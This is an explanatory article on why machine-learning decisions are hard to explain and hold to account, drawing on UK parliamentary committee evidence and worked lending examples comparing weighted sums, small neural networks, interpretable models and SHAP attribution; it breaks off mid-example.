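# Human control and unexplained wrong decisions in machine-learning systems

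## What did MPs ask about decisions that nobody can explain?

Machine-learning systems derive their decision rules from data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders use them to assess credit applications, police forces to forecast who will reoffend, and hospitals to help with diagnosis. Like the people they advise or replace, these systems make mistakes. A decision may rest on false facts, break the rule it should apply, or predict something that never happens. The people who built the system, use it or are affected by it may also all be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. Computer scientists call this opacity, or the black box problem. It affects control, because people who do not know why a system makes errors may not know how to prevent them. It also affects accountability, which is the duty of an identified person or body to answer for a decision,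 give reasons and face consequences.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took the matter up in 2016. It is a select committee, a small group of MPs from several parties whom the House appoints to oversee one part of government, in this case the Government Office for Science and its associated bodies. It can summon witnesses, call for papers and publish its conclusions, but it cannot change the law or oblige ministers to take its advice. According to the public page for its *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, it does not look at individual cases or complaints. Someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a mortgage could have written to the committee about the general problem, but the committee could not have overturned the refusal.

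The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the Government had failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The committee received 67 written submissions and heard twelve witnesses. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), is mostly about jobs, skills and research money, and has only a few pages on decisions that nobody can explain. A backbencher who had just admitted to being lost gave the clearest statement of that problem.

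### The exchange of 24 May 2016

In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May, Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked the first panel how anyone could ensure that a system which learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended. Stephen Muggleton, who spoke for an international society of AI researchers, answered that engineers needed a way to identify precisely where a failure lay so that they could retrain the system. Nick Jennings, of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that engineers willing to pay for the tools could now prove that an unchanging program will do one thing and will not do another, but that nobody really knew how to do this in general for programs that adapt.

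Graham Stringer, the Labour MP for Blackley and Broughton, put much the same question to the second panel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that people could understand the underlying algorithms but not how the systems were making decisions. Stringer said he was not sure he completely understood the questions or the answers, then asked how anyone could have "accountability and control" of a system without knowing why and how it came to its conclusions.

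Cotton-Barratt called this "a real obstacle" and said that "transparency" could mean different things. A system may be transparent to the people who wrote the program, to the people who use it, or to anybody who looks, and in varying detail. For example, a lender's engineers may know a good deal about a credit model that an applicant knows nothing about. An applicant who learns that the model uses income and past payments still does not know why it turned her down. Cotton-Barratt thought that confidence in these systems could grow as people came to understand them in finer detail, but he did not claim that people had that understanding in 2016.

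The other witness, Richard Moyes, came from Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns against weapons causing unnecessary harm. He suggested that if armed forces insist that somebody is accountable for the use of a weapon, that person may decline to use a system whose workings they cannot follow and whose behaviour they cannot predict. Accountability would then discourage the use of opaque technology. Moyes added, with good reason, that he was not proposing to rely on this. It works only where the institution enforces accountability and where users notice how little they understand and are free to refuse. A military commander may have that freedom, but a clerk whose employer has already bought the software probably does not.

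Stringer then moved from weapons to surgery. He asked how a patient, who can talk to the person who starts a surgical machine but not to the machine, can give permission for the machine's decision, and whether this would limit the use of such systems. "It could," said Cotton-Barratt, and Stringer told him that this was a political answer. Cotton-Barratt's fuller answer included the best argument on the other side, that people may reasonably accept an opaque system if the statistics show that it is safer than doing without it. A patient who must choose between a surgeon who can explain everything and a machine that kills fewer people has some reason to choose the machine. Cotton-Barratt granted this, but he held that accepting an opaque system has a drawback and that perhaps we should be unhappy with people for doing so.

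Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the session, doubted that understanding was the right thing to ask for. Few people would ever follow the algorithms, she suggested, but they might learn to trust an active verification process that stood between them and the system and assured them that it had not learned to do something different. Aviation, which Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, had brought up earlier in the day, is an obvious model. Passengers who could not explain how an aircraft works still board it because a regulator has checked it.

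Cotton-Barratt welcomed the idea as another form of transparency, which seems too generous. A test may show that a diagnostic program is right about 98 patients in 100 without showing why it was wrong about the other two. Verification gives people grounds for relying on a system in advance, but Stringer had also asked about accountability, and a person who must account for a decision needs to be able to explain the case that went wrong.

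### Rules that people write and rules that programs learn

Cotton-Barratt's remark that people understand the algorithms but not the decisions makes sense when we look at what a programmer does in each kind of software.

An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a well-defined problem, such as keeping junk out of an email inbox. In conventional software, the programmer writes the whole rule. A junk filter might move a message to the junk folder if it contains the word "lottery" and the sender is not in the address book. If the filter junks a genuine email from a lottery company, anyone who can read the code can find the line responsible and change it.

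To build a learning filter, the developer first collects thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. These are the training data. The program turns each message into a list of numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, which might record how often particular words occur, and computes a score:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If *s* exceeds some threshold, the message goes in the junk folder. The weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ determine how much each feature of a message counts. A learning algorithm sets them, rather than a programmer. It starts with arbitrary weights, compares the program's verdicts with labels that people gave, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The developer wrote that procedure and may understand it perfectly, but did not write the rule that sorts the mail, which is the final list of weights.

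*Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), the later report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, draws a similar contrast between conventional algorithms, which programmers code in full, and machine-learning algorithms, which they instruct only through objectives. The committee was right that programmers do not write the learned rule themselves, but it slightly overstated the contrast. Developers also choose the data, the form of the score and when to stop training, and a bad choice in any of these can produce a bad rule.

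A patient reader can work out what the filter is doing when it has only a dozen weights. Most of the successes that had impressed the committee relied on "deep learning", which passes numbers through so many layers of calculation that a reader can no longer follow them.

### Can testing replace understanding?

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee returned to verification a month after Stringer's exchange. In its *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June, the Conservative MP Tania Mathias asked how one could verify that a system which plans, learns and adapts was still working as originally intended, which she called "the Hollywood question". Michael Osborne, an associate professor of machine learning at Oxford, said that it was not a Hollywood question and that much current research was about exactly this problem.

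Osborne said that researchers in his field had been chasing slightly better performance on well-defined problems, such as classifying images or translating text, and had treated interpreting the resulting algorithms as a secondary goal. He thought that verification was achievable and that his colleagues were making progress. He also described himself as a critic of deep learning, because he thought it made verification harder than some other techniques did. On this view, opacity is partly a choice, and people who want a system they can check may have to give up the technique with the best recent results.

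Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London who works on AI in education, told the same session that some AI systems are entirely transparent. Certain tutoring programs show teachers and pupils how they reached a decision and why, since seeing the reasons helps the pupil to learn. Luckin also raised a difficulty for Blackwood's proposal of the month before. She said that people need some understanding of their own to know whether the verification they are offered is genuine. Mathias thought that this expected a lot of users, and found it "quite scary". Luckin's objection does not seem to defeat the proposal. Not every patient has to understand the test of a diagnostic system, but someone whom patients have reason to trust must understand it and be independent enough to report a failure.

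In 2016, the US-based Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the UK Computing Research Committee, a panel of senior British computer scientists, said in a joint response that it was critical to be able to prove, test and measure the reliability and safety of these systems before deploying them. They judged that work on verifying them was still at an early stage. They added that very few AI systems could explain their own reasoning, however well they performed.

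In *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, his written evidence of May 2016, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory asked how we investigate the logic behind an AI system's decision when that decision turns out to be disastrously wrong. The committee reasonably read this as a demand that the logic be open to inspection. Winfield gave two reasons for thinking that the demand would be hard to meet.

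Systems that learn are hard to verify for two reasons. The first is that verification normally assumes a system's behaviour stays the same. A learning system's behaviour changes, so what engineers established about it no longer holds once it has learned more. (A developer can avoid this by fixing the weights before release, but the system then stops improving in use.) The second is the black box problem. Deep-learning systems are artificial neural networks, and Winfield wrote that it is impossible to find out why a trained network makes a particular decision by examining its internal structure. He thought that research might solve the first problem. The second might be intractable for neural networks, though engineers could avoid it by building AI in other ways. Meanwhile, makers of safety-critical software were keeping AI out of their products.

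Winfield's word "impossible" was stronger than anything Osborne said a month later, and the two men disagreed about how much of an explanation research could recover. But both suggested using methods other than neural networks where a system must be open to checking. Dave Coplin of Microsoft told the committee that he must be able to see the pattern or rules that had produced an outcome. If Winfield was right, the most successful systems of the day could not provide this.

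### A strange move in a board game

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and its witnesses both discussed AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In one of its wins, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that the commentators assumed it had malfunctioned. The committee observed that AlphaGo could not explain the move and that people could not fully work out the reasons for it either. Muggleton said in evidence that only the human who lost such a match could explain what had happened in it.

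The committee said that being unable to explain a decision matters a good deal when algorithms take over from people in financial decisions or medical diagnosis, though not in a game, where the stakes are low. Patients may be unwilling to accept a treatment just because the algorithm is supposed to be good, and may want a clear justification from a human being. The committee drew this point from work by Nesta, an innovation foundation, which also warned that people would come to mistrust the outputs of systems if they could not see the reasoning behind them.

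Go also differs from medicine and finance in that every game has a clear result. The commentators mistook a good move for a blunder, but they learned from the result the same day that they were wrong, without anybody having to explain the move. Medicine and finance seldom offer so clear a test, and sometimes they offer none. In a later inquiry, Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee an example from banking, which it reported in 2018. A bank trains its algorithm to lend to people who are sufficiently likely to repay. The bank has little data about one applicant's group, so the algorithm cannot reach the required certainty, and the bank turns her away. She might have been an excellent risk, but the results will never show it because she had no loan to repay. When outcomes cannot reveal an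 error, the reasons for the decision are nearly the only thing left to check.

AlphaGo's move was also a good one. The example shows that a system can be opaque even to experts, and that they may mistake an unfamiliar success for a fault, but it doesn't show how to diagnose a real fault.

### Lost control and missing explanation

Stringer asked about accountability and control together, and people who worry about automated decisions often treat two complaints as one. The first is that people no longer determine the decision, and the second is that they cannot say why it was wrong. Both may well be true of a system, but either can be true without the other.

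The National Health Service's breast-screening programme is a case in which people lost control of decisions but could explain what went wrong. Software automatically invited women for screening when they reached the appropriate age. In May 2018 the Commons heard that a "computer algorithm failure" had left out women aged between 68 and 71. The committee noted that the cause, as then understood, was a coding error. On that account, no official had decided to leave these women out, and none was reviewing their cases individually. The software made very large numbers of decisions without human judgement, and some of them broke the rule it was meant to apply. Still, the cause was easy to explain, and a programmer could correct it.

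Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is the reverse case. The force developed it with a researcher at the University of Cambridge to help officers decide whether a suspect was eligible for deferred prosecution. HART forecasts the risk that the suspect will offend again. It uses 34 predictors, including past criminal behaviour, age, gender and (at first) postcode, and its developers trained it on more than 100,000 custody events from a five-year period. The officer still makes the decision, and so keeps control, at least on paper. Suppose HART rates a man as likely to offend, the officer has him prosecuted, and he never offends again. The officer can say that he relied on the forecast, but he can hardly say what in the past custody events produced it. Some people at high risk do stay out of trouble, so the officer would need the reasons for the forecast to tell whether it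 came from a bad rule or was wrong by chance.

Lack of human control and lack of explanation need different remedies. Requiring an official to approve every decision may restore human control without revealing why the software recommended what it did. Control isn't restored by explaining a decision to someone who has no power to change it. Control also comes in degrees, as Moyes told the committee when explaining why his organisation asks for "meaningful" human control of weapons. A commander who picks out a single object and sends a weapon to strike it has determined what happens. A commander who releases a weapon over a wide area for a long time, to attack anything on a list of target types, cannot say beforehand where it will strike, even if he knows the list by heart and can explain every strike afterwards.

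### How the question reached mortgages and police cells

In its October 2016 report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee judged it too soon for sector-wide regulations. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to work out principles and advise the Government on any regulation. The Government replied in 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already doing such work. In 2018 the committee complained that their study had restated important principles of data protection without addressing algorithms more generally.

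By then the committee had returned to the subject. It had invited the public to suggest topics for scrutiny, under the title "My Science Inquiry", and Stephanie Mathisen of Sense about Science, a charity that promotes the public use of evidence, proposed algorithms. She wanted the MPs to ask how far algorithms make biases worse or better, and argued that people need to be able to challenge, understand and regulate algorithms' decisions. The committee opened an inquiry in February 2017, but it lapsed when the Government called a general election. The new Parliament's committee, chaired by Norman Lamb and with Stringer still a member, revived it that September. The terms of reference, which the computer scientist Tom Crick posted on his website (Crick (2017), in *Commons Select Committee inquiry*), include the scope for people to fully understand and challenge a decision made by an algorithm.

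The word "challenge" reflects a change in the MPs' viewpoint. In 2016 they had mostly taken the viewpoint of those in charge, asking whether a robot would keep doing what its makers intended. The new inquiry looked at decisions about mortgages, job applications and criminal sentences, and gave more attention to the people affected. It received 78 submissions, including those from before the election, and heard 21 witnesses.

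One of them, Louise Amoore, a professor of political geography at Durham University, applied Stringer's worry to the courtroom. When the evidence is a DNA match, a photograph or an eyewitness's word, a lawyer can always ask how somebody arrived at that judgement. She told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that lawyers can no longer do this with a machine-learning algorithm. A lawyer can question the expert who interprets a photograph, for example, but Amoore's point is that a learned rule may have no expert who could testify in the same way. The committee saw a related danger in rules that rest on mere correlation. Because people find it hard to understand a learned rule fully, they also find it hard to notice when it relies on a pattern with no cause behind it.

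The committee also quoted a study for the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation, which attributes part of the problem to the division of labour. A tool's developer may not know how buyers will use it, and its users may not fully understand how it works. When one firm builds a system and a police force or a bank runs it, explaining a wrong decision may therefore require knowledge that no single person has. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, had asked to whom a system is transparent, as though somebody, at least among its programmers, might understand all of it.

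## Why can the builders of a system not say why it went wrong?

A lender may be unable to explain why it turned down a good customer even if it gathers its own data, trains its own model and makes its own loans. An invented example shows how this happens. The lender knows three facts about each applicant: annual income, the number of payments missed on earlier debts, and years at the current address.

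### How the lender trains its rule

The lender trains its rule much as the developer of the junk filter did. Its examples are the records of several thousand past borrowers, each with the three facts and a label for whether the borrower repaid, and the rule is again a weighted sum that starts with arbitrary weights. To measure its errors, the program first turns each borrower's score *s* into a probability of repayment:

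*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

A common measure of error is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the rule gave to the actual outcome. If the rule gave a borrower a 90 per cent chance of repaying, the error is about 0.1 if she repaid and about 2.3 if she defaulted. The program adds up the errors for all the borrowers, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the total, and moves every weight a little in the direction that does. It repeats this until the total stops falling. Somebody at the lender then chooses the threshold.

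Suppose that training produces this rule, and that the lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above:

score = 0.04 × income (in £ thousand) − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address − 1.0

The weight of 0.9 resulted from many small adjustments, each based on all the borrowers at once. A developer asked why it is 0.9 and not 0.7 can only say that 0.9 fitted the past borrowers better. This hardly matters with three weights, because anyone can see what each one does.

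An applicant earns £30,000, has lived at her address for four years and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.3, and the lender refuses her. She protests that she has never missed a payment, and the lender finds that a clerk entered somebody else's missed payment on her file. Her correct score is +0.6, which is high enough for approval. The false entry took 0.9 off her score and she fell short by only 0.3, so any member of staff could trace the refusal to that entry and show her the arithmetic by hand.

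### The same loan with two hidden units

The lender now replaces the weighted sum with a very small neural network. Two intermediate quantities, which engineers call hidden units, stand between the facts and the score:

*h*₁ = max(0, 0.04 × income − 0.9 × missed payments)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.9 × missed payments − 0.1 × years at address)

score = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5

The "max(0, …)" means that a unit contributes nothing when its sum is negative. This lets a network fit patterns that a weighted sum cannot, such as when a fact matters for some people but not for others. For our applicant, *h*₁ is 0.3 and *h*₂ is 0.5, so she scores −0.7. With the record corrected, *h*₁ is 1.2 and *h*₂ is 0, so she scores +0.7. The network makes the same two decisions as the weighted sum, but its weights are much harder to interpret.

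Years at the address now count only for some applicants who have missed payments. Somebody with a clean record gains nothing by staying put, and somebody with one missed payment gains 0.1 a year for nine years and then nothing more. Income behaves just as oddly. An applicant with two missed payments gets no credit for earning more until she earns over £45,000. The cost of a missed payment varies too, as these scores for an applicant with £30,000 and four years at her address show:

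| Missed payments | Weighted sum | Cost of the latest one | Small network | Cost of the latest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | | +0.7 | |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −2.1 | 0.9 | −2.8 | 0.9 |

The figure 0.9 appears twice in the network, but it no longer shows how much a missed payment counts against the applicant, because that depends on her income, her years at the address and how many other payments she has missed.

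A patient reader can still fully understand this network. Its two units are each either on or off, which makes four cases, and within each case the network is just a weighted sum. But every extra unit doubles the number of possible cases, so twenty units allow about a million, although most of these could never occur with only three facts as input. Large networks have billions of weights in many layers, and may take thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of a scan. Their engineers can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, so in one sense they know exactly how the score arose, but they still couldn't tell the applicant anything that she or they would recognise as a reason.

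### Which errors have a cause in the single case?

The clerical error is as easy to confirm in the network as in the weighted sum. The lender deletes the false entry, runs the program again and sees the refusal become an approval, all without needing to understand the weights. How much opacity matters therefore depends on the kind of error, and false input is the only common kind whose cause is reliably in the affected person's file.

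Even errors in the input are hard to find when the file is long. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 entries for each person. The computer scientist Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73 per cent. Because the formula is secret, a defendant who suspects an error cannot use it to work out which entries to check.

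Wrong labels in the training data can lead a program to refuse an applicant whose own file is accurate. Suppose the lender's records list many past borrowers as defaulters because its payment system lost their payments. The program will learn to refuse people like them, and checking the applicant's file line by line will not reveal the error, because the false statements are about other people. A label can also be accurate and still record the wrong thing. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that training a recruitment algorithm on past hires amounts to showing it your best current people and asking for more of the same. If a firm has mostly hired men, the label "hired" partly records the candidate's sex.

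A proxy is an input that stands in for something else. Removing race from the data does not remove its influence if the program can infer it from postcodes or past patterns of crime. Louise Amoore told the committee that this had happened in the United States. Durham Constabulary took the postcode out of HART after a review, amid concerns that it could count against people from poorer areas. Rudin describes a neural network for reading x-rays that had picked up the word "portable" in the images. The word describes the equipment, though hospitals presumably use portable machines for people too ill to move. We can see in the weighted sum how much a suspicious input contributed to one decision, but we have to compare many people to learn what that input stands for.

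A rule that once worked can fail when conditions change. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, predicted outbreaks from people's Google searches and at first closely matched official American figures. It reportedly went wrong when news coverage led people who were not ill to search for flu. The invented lender would have a similar problem if all wages rose by 10 per cent and prices rose with them. An applicant on £33,000 would score 0.12 more than she used to at £30,000, although she would be no better able to repay. Her file would be correct, and the training data were correct when the lender collected them. Somebody would find the fault only by comparing recent predictions with recent results.

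The threshold is different because a person chose it and can be asked about it. If a lender earns £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £1,000 on each default, it breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of repayment, which is a score of 0. If it loses £4,000 on each default instead, it breaks even at 80 per cent, a score of about 1.4. Keeping the threshold at 0 would then be a mistake, however good the weights were. A single default does not prove that the threshold was wrong, but meeting minutes may well record who set it and why.

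Any statistical rule will also make some unavoidable errors. Take 100 applicants with the same corrected record as ours. They all score +0.6, which means a 65 per cent chance of repaying, so if that estimate is right, about 35 will default. A lender that approves them all is wrong about 35 people, and one that refuses them all is wrong about 65. No rule that uses only these three facts can tell the applicants apart, however many weights it has. One of the 35 may have defaulted because she lost her job. That explains the default, but it is not a fault in the rule that an engineer could find. Durham Constabulary reasonably warned the committee against demanding "some hypothetical perfection" and suggested asking what would happen without such models. But in a single case, an unavoidable error can look exactly like one caused by bad labels.

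### Secrecy, expertise and scale

So far the lender's staff could see everything and understand most of it, but often that isn't possible. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by people's lack of technical expertise, and by the scale and mathematics of the learned rule.

A system that would be easy to understand may be kept secret. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter. The predictions rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models showed it to be dangerous and people found their cars covered in ash. Rudin writes that we will never find out how the model could be so wrong. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders cannot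 tell whether anyone in the company could have explained the error.

Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, but it does little to help people who cannot understand what is disclosed. They need training or an expert they trust. Scale is a harder problem because even experts struggle to understand very large systems. Pavel Klimov of the Law Society's technology group told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that people "may not even know or understand why a wrong decision has been taken". He was describing machine learning in general, which is too broad because it includes simple methods such as the weighted sum. His description fits large networks much better.

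The philosopher Paul Humphreys has given the best account of what is special about deep networks, which Ratti (2026) sets out and partly disputes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Humphreys argues that people build the hardware and choose the general design, but the computer constructs the internal representations, the intermediate quantities through which the network describes each case. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Traditionally, a psychiatrist helps to choose a model's features, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can later discuss whether a prediction that relied on them made medical sense. A deep network makes its own features from the raw scan, and these have no names and may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a word for. In the small loan network, *h*₂ is such a feature. We might call it "missed payments not yet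 offset by a settled address", but we invented that name afterwards, and it would be much harder to invent one for the millionth unit of a large network.

Ratti rejects the conclusion that people have therefore lost control, because scientists still control other important parts of a machine-learning system. The lender does decide which borrowers the system learns from, what counts as repayment and where to set the threshold, and it can answer for those choices. But even if it chose sensibly, it may still be unable to say why the system was wrong about one applicant.

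Training can also involve a third party besides developers and users. Developers often buy their training data from brokers and may be unable to find out on what basis the data were originally collected. Researchers at Nottingham and Oxford told the committee that, once firms sell algorithms inside software packages and cloud services and others train them on new data, nobody views the code and the data together at any point. If the label "defaulted" meant something different to the broker, the developer has no reason to suspect it, and the lender's staff may not know that the broker exists. This primarily makes the error harder to find, but it also complicates the question of who should pay for it.

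With ordinary software, too, different people sometimes hold different parts of the necessary knowledge. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) compares payroll software with self-driving cars. Tax law is ambiguous and keeps changing, which causes problems for payroll software, but a tax expert can help the engineers. Engineers cannot always predict what a self-driving car will do, and they have no equivalent expert to consult.

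### Does accuracy require opacity?

The lender could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping its weighted sum. The usual argument against doing so is that complex models make fewer mistakes.

Researchers on a medical project in the mid-1990s faced this choice, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a weighted sum like the lender's, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers rejected the network despite this large difference.

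They did so because a third method, less accurate than the network, produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care they got there made them less likely to die than other patients. A system that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

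The researchers inferred that the network had learned the same thing, but they had not found this by inspecting it. They could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma entry, but they worried that they could not know what else needed repair. When logistic regression made the same mistake about asthma, they could fix it by changing one weight.

Ordinary testing would not have helped much. The test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data, so a model that counted asthma as protective would have scored better on the test. When labels mislead in this way, the error improves accuracy on past cases, and an expert who reads the rule may be the only person who can catch it.

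Caruana and colleagues did not want to give up accuracy, so they used a generalised additive model. It replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *f* shows how the score rises and falls with one fact, regardless of the other facts, and a doctor can view it as a graph. Their version also has a few terms for pairs of facts. On data from 14,199 patients, it scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could delete that graph. In a second study, of 30-day hospital readmissions, it did about as well as the best opaque method.

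The results are impressive, but the pneumonia table does not include a neural network. In the 1990s the network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model may have come close to the network without matching it. In the new graphs, chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared protective, probably for the same reason as asthma. A later conference presentation, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing, which supports the decision to reject it better than any accuracy figure could.

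### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade interpretability for accuracy. In her own work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has yet to find a high-stakes decision that needs a complete black box. Her claim is strongest for structured data, which means tables whose columns mean something, such as income or age.

When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team found errors in the data because they could read the results, and correcting those errors produced much larger gains. She also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.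 In another of her examples, a program trained on records from Broward County, Florida, produced a short rule for predicting arrest within two years: it predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 130 entries. COMPAS is not machine learning, however, so the comparison shows only that a complicated secret tool was no better than three rules.

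The program that found those rules minimises

(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy that the developer will give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, another rule must correct at least 1 per cent of the cases to earn its place. So Rudin's own method allows for a trade-off, and what she disputes is that the price has to be high.

Rudin argues that because data are finite, many different models may come within, say, 1 per cent of the best accuracy. She calls these the Rashomon set, and argues that a large set will probably contain at least one model that people can read. She presents this as a theory that still needs testing, and even a large set may not contain such a model.

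Models in the set may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, which makes a single decision harder to explain. An applicant on £30,000 with one missed payment and eight years at her address scores +0.1 on our weighted sum and −0.3 on the small network. If the two models are equally accurate, part of the reason for her refusal is that the lender happened to pick the network, and examining the network won't reveal that.

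### What the comparisons show

Rudin was not the first to doubt the benefits of complex models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who had found years earlier that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. But the last few per cent may affect a great many loans or patients.

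Newer comparisons give mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible outcome equal weight. On all seven, the best black box scored higher than the better of two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree. The gap ranges from about 0.015 to 0.19, and at its widest the black box scored 0.64 and the simple model 0.45. This is real evidence against a strong reading of Rudin's claim. However, the researchers were promoting their own method, an interpretable neural network, which closed nearly all of the widest gap but still trailed clearly on another dataset. Rudin had also already objected to such comparisons. She thinks it is unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with the latest black box, and a fixed dataset leaves no room for the improvements that come from reading a model and then correcting the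 data.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports tests of a more readable version of a large pre-trained network on 55 datasets with two possible outcomes, such as whether or not a loan is repaid. The readable version was right 82.9 per cent of the time and the best opaque version 83.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, only the last step seems to be readable, where the model weighs up past examples that resemble the new one. A lender could tell an applicant which earlier borrowers had counted against her, but would still not know why the network treated them as similar to her.

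Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They did not test black boxes, though they cite another team's comparison of additive models as strong evidence against the trade-off. For yes-or-no questions, they found no stable ranking and no reliable way to tell in advance which method would do best. Methods that keep a model small took considerably longer to train. A lender may therefore have to try several methods before deciding that none is good enough, and Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts who can do this. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed decision costs more than an analyst's time. She also suspects a commercial motive for opacity, because it is hard to charge for a one-sentence rule.

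People also disagree about what counts as readable. Rudin, citing psychological research, says that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Caruana's pneumonia model has 56 graphs. A doctor can check each graph, which is how the researchers caught the asthma pattern, but she cannot keep all 56 in mind at once. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats additive models as highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and notes that they are harder to read when they have more than two possible outcomes.

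When a lender has a table of meaningful facts, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. One of Rudin's proposals would do this by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. The lender could still choose the black box, but it would have to state how much accuracy it had gained.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of pixels is no easier to understand than a long one. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains for images. Her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of earlier photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A user can see which parts were matched,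 but not why the network rated them as similar.

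## Can the reason for a decision be recovered afterwards?

A lender that already relies on a large network, or a hospital that needs one to read scans, cannot easily switch to a model that people can understand, so it has to look for the reasons for a decision afterwards. Engineers can vary the input and watch the output, or examine the network's internal calculations. If the network is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, they can also ask it to write out its reasoning.

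The applicant refused by the invented lender is a useful test case because we already know that a clerk put somebody else's missed payment on her file.

### Sharing out the score

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, its best-known form. SHAP adapts a game theory rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. Here the team members are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference between her score and the average score.

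To calculate the shares, we start with an applicant about whom we know nothing and give her the average score. We then reveal the facts one at a time and note how far the score moves at each step. Since the order may matter, we do this for every possible order and take the average. For fact *i*, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set *S* of facts that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score we would expect if we knew only the facts in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly those facts come before *i*.

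In the lender's weighted sum, a fact changes the score by the same amount no matter when we reveal it. If we also treat the facts as independent, the formula simplifies to the fact's weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns £35,000, has 0.5 missed payments and has lived at her address for six years, which gives an average score of 0.55.

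| Fact | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 30 | 35 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Years at address | 4 | 6 | 0.1 | −0.20 |

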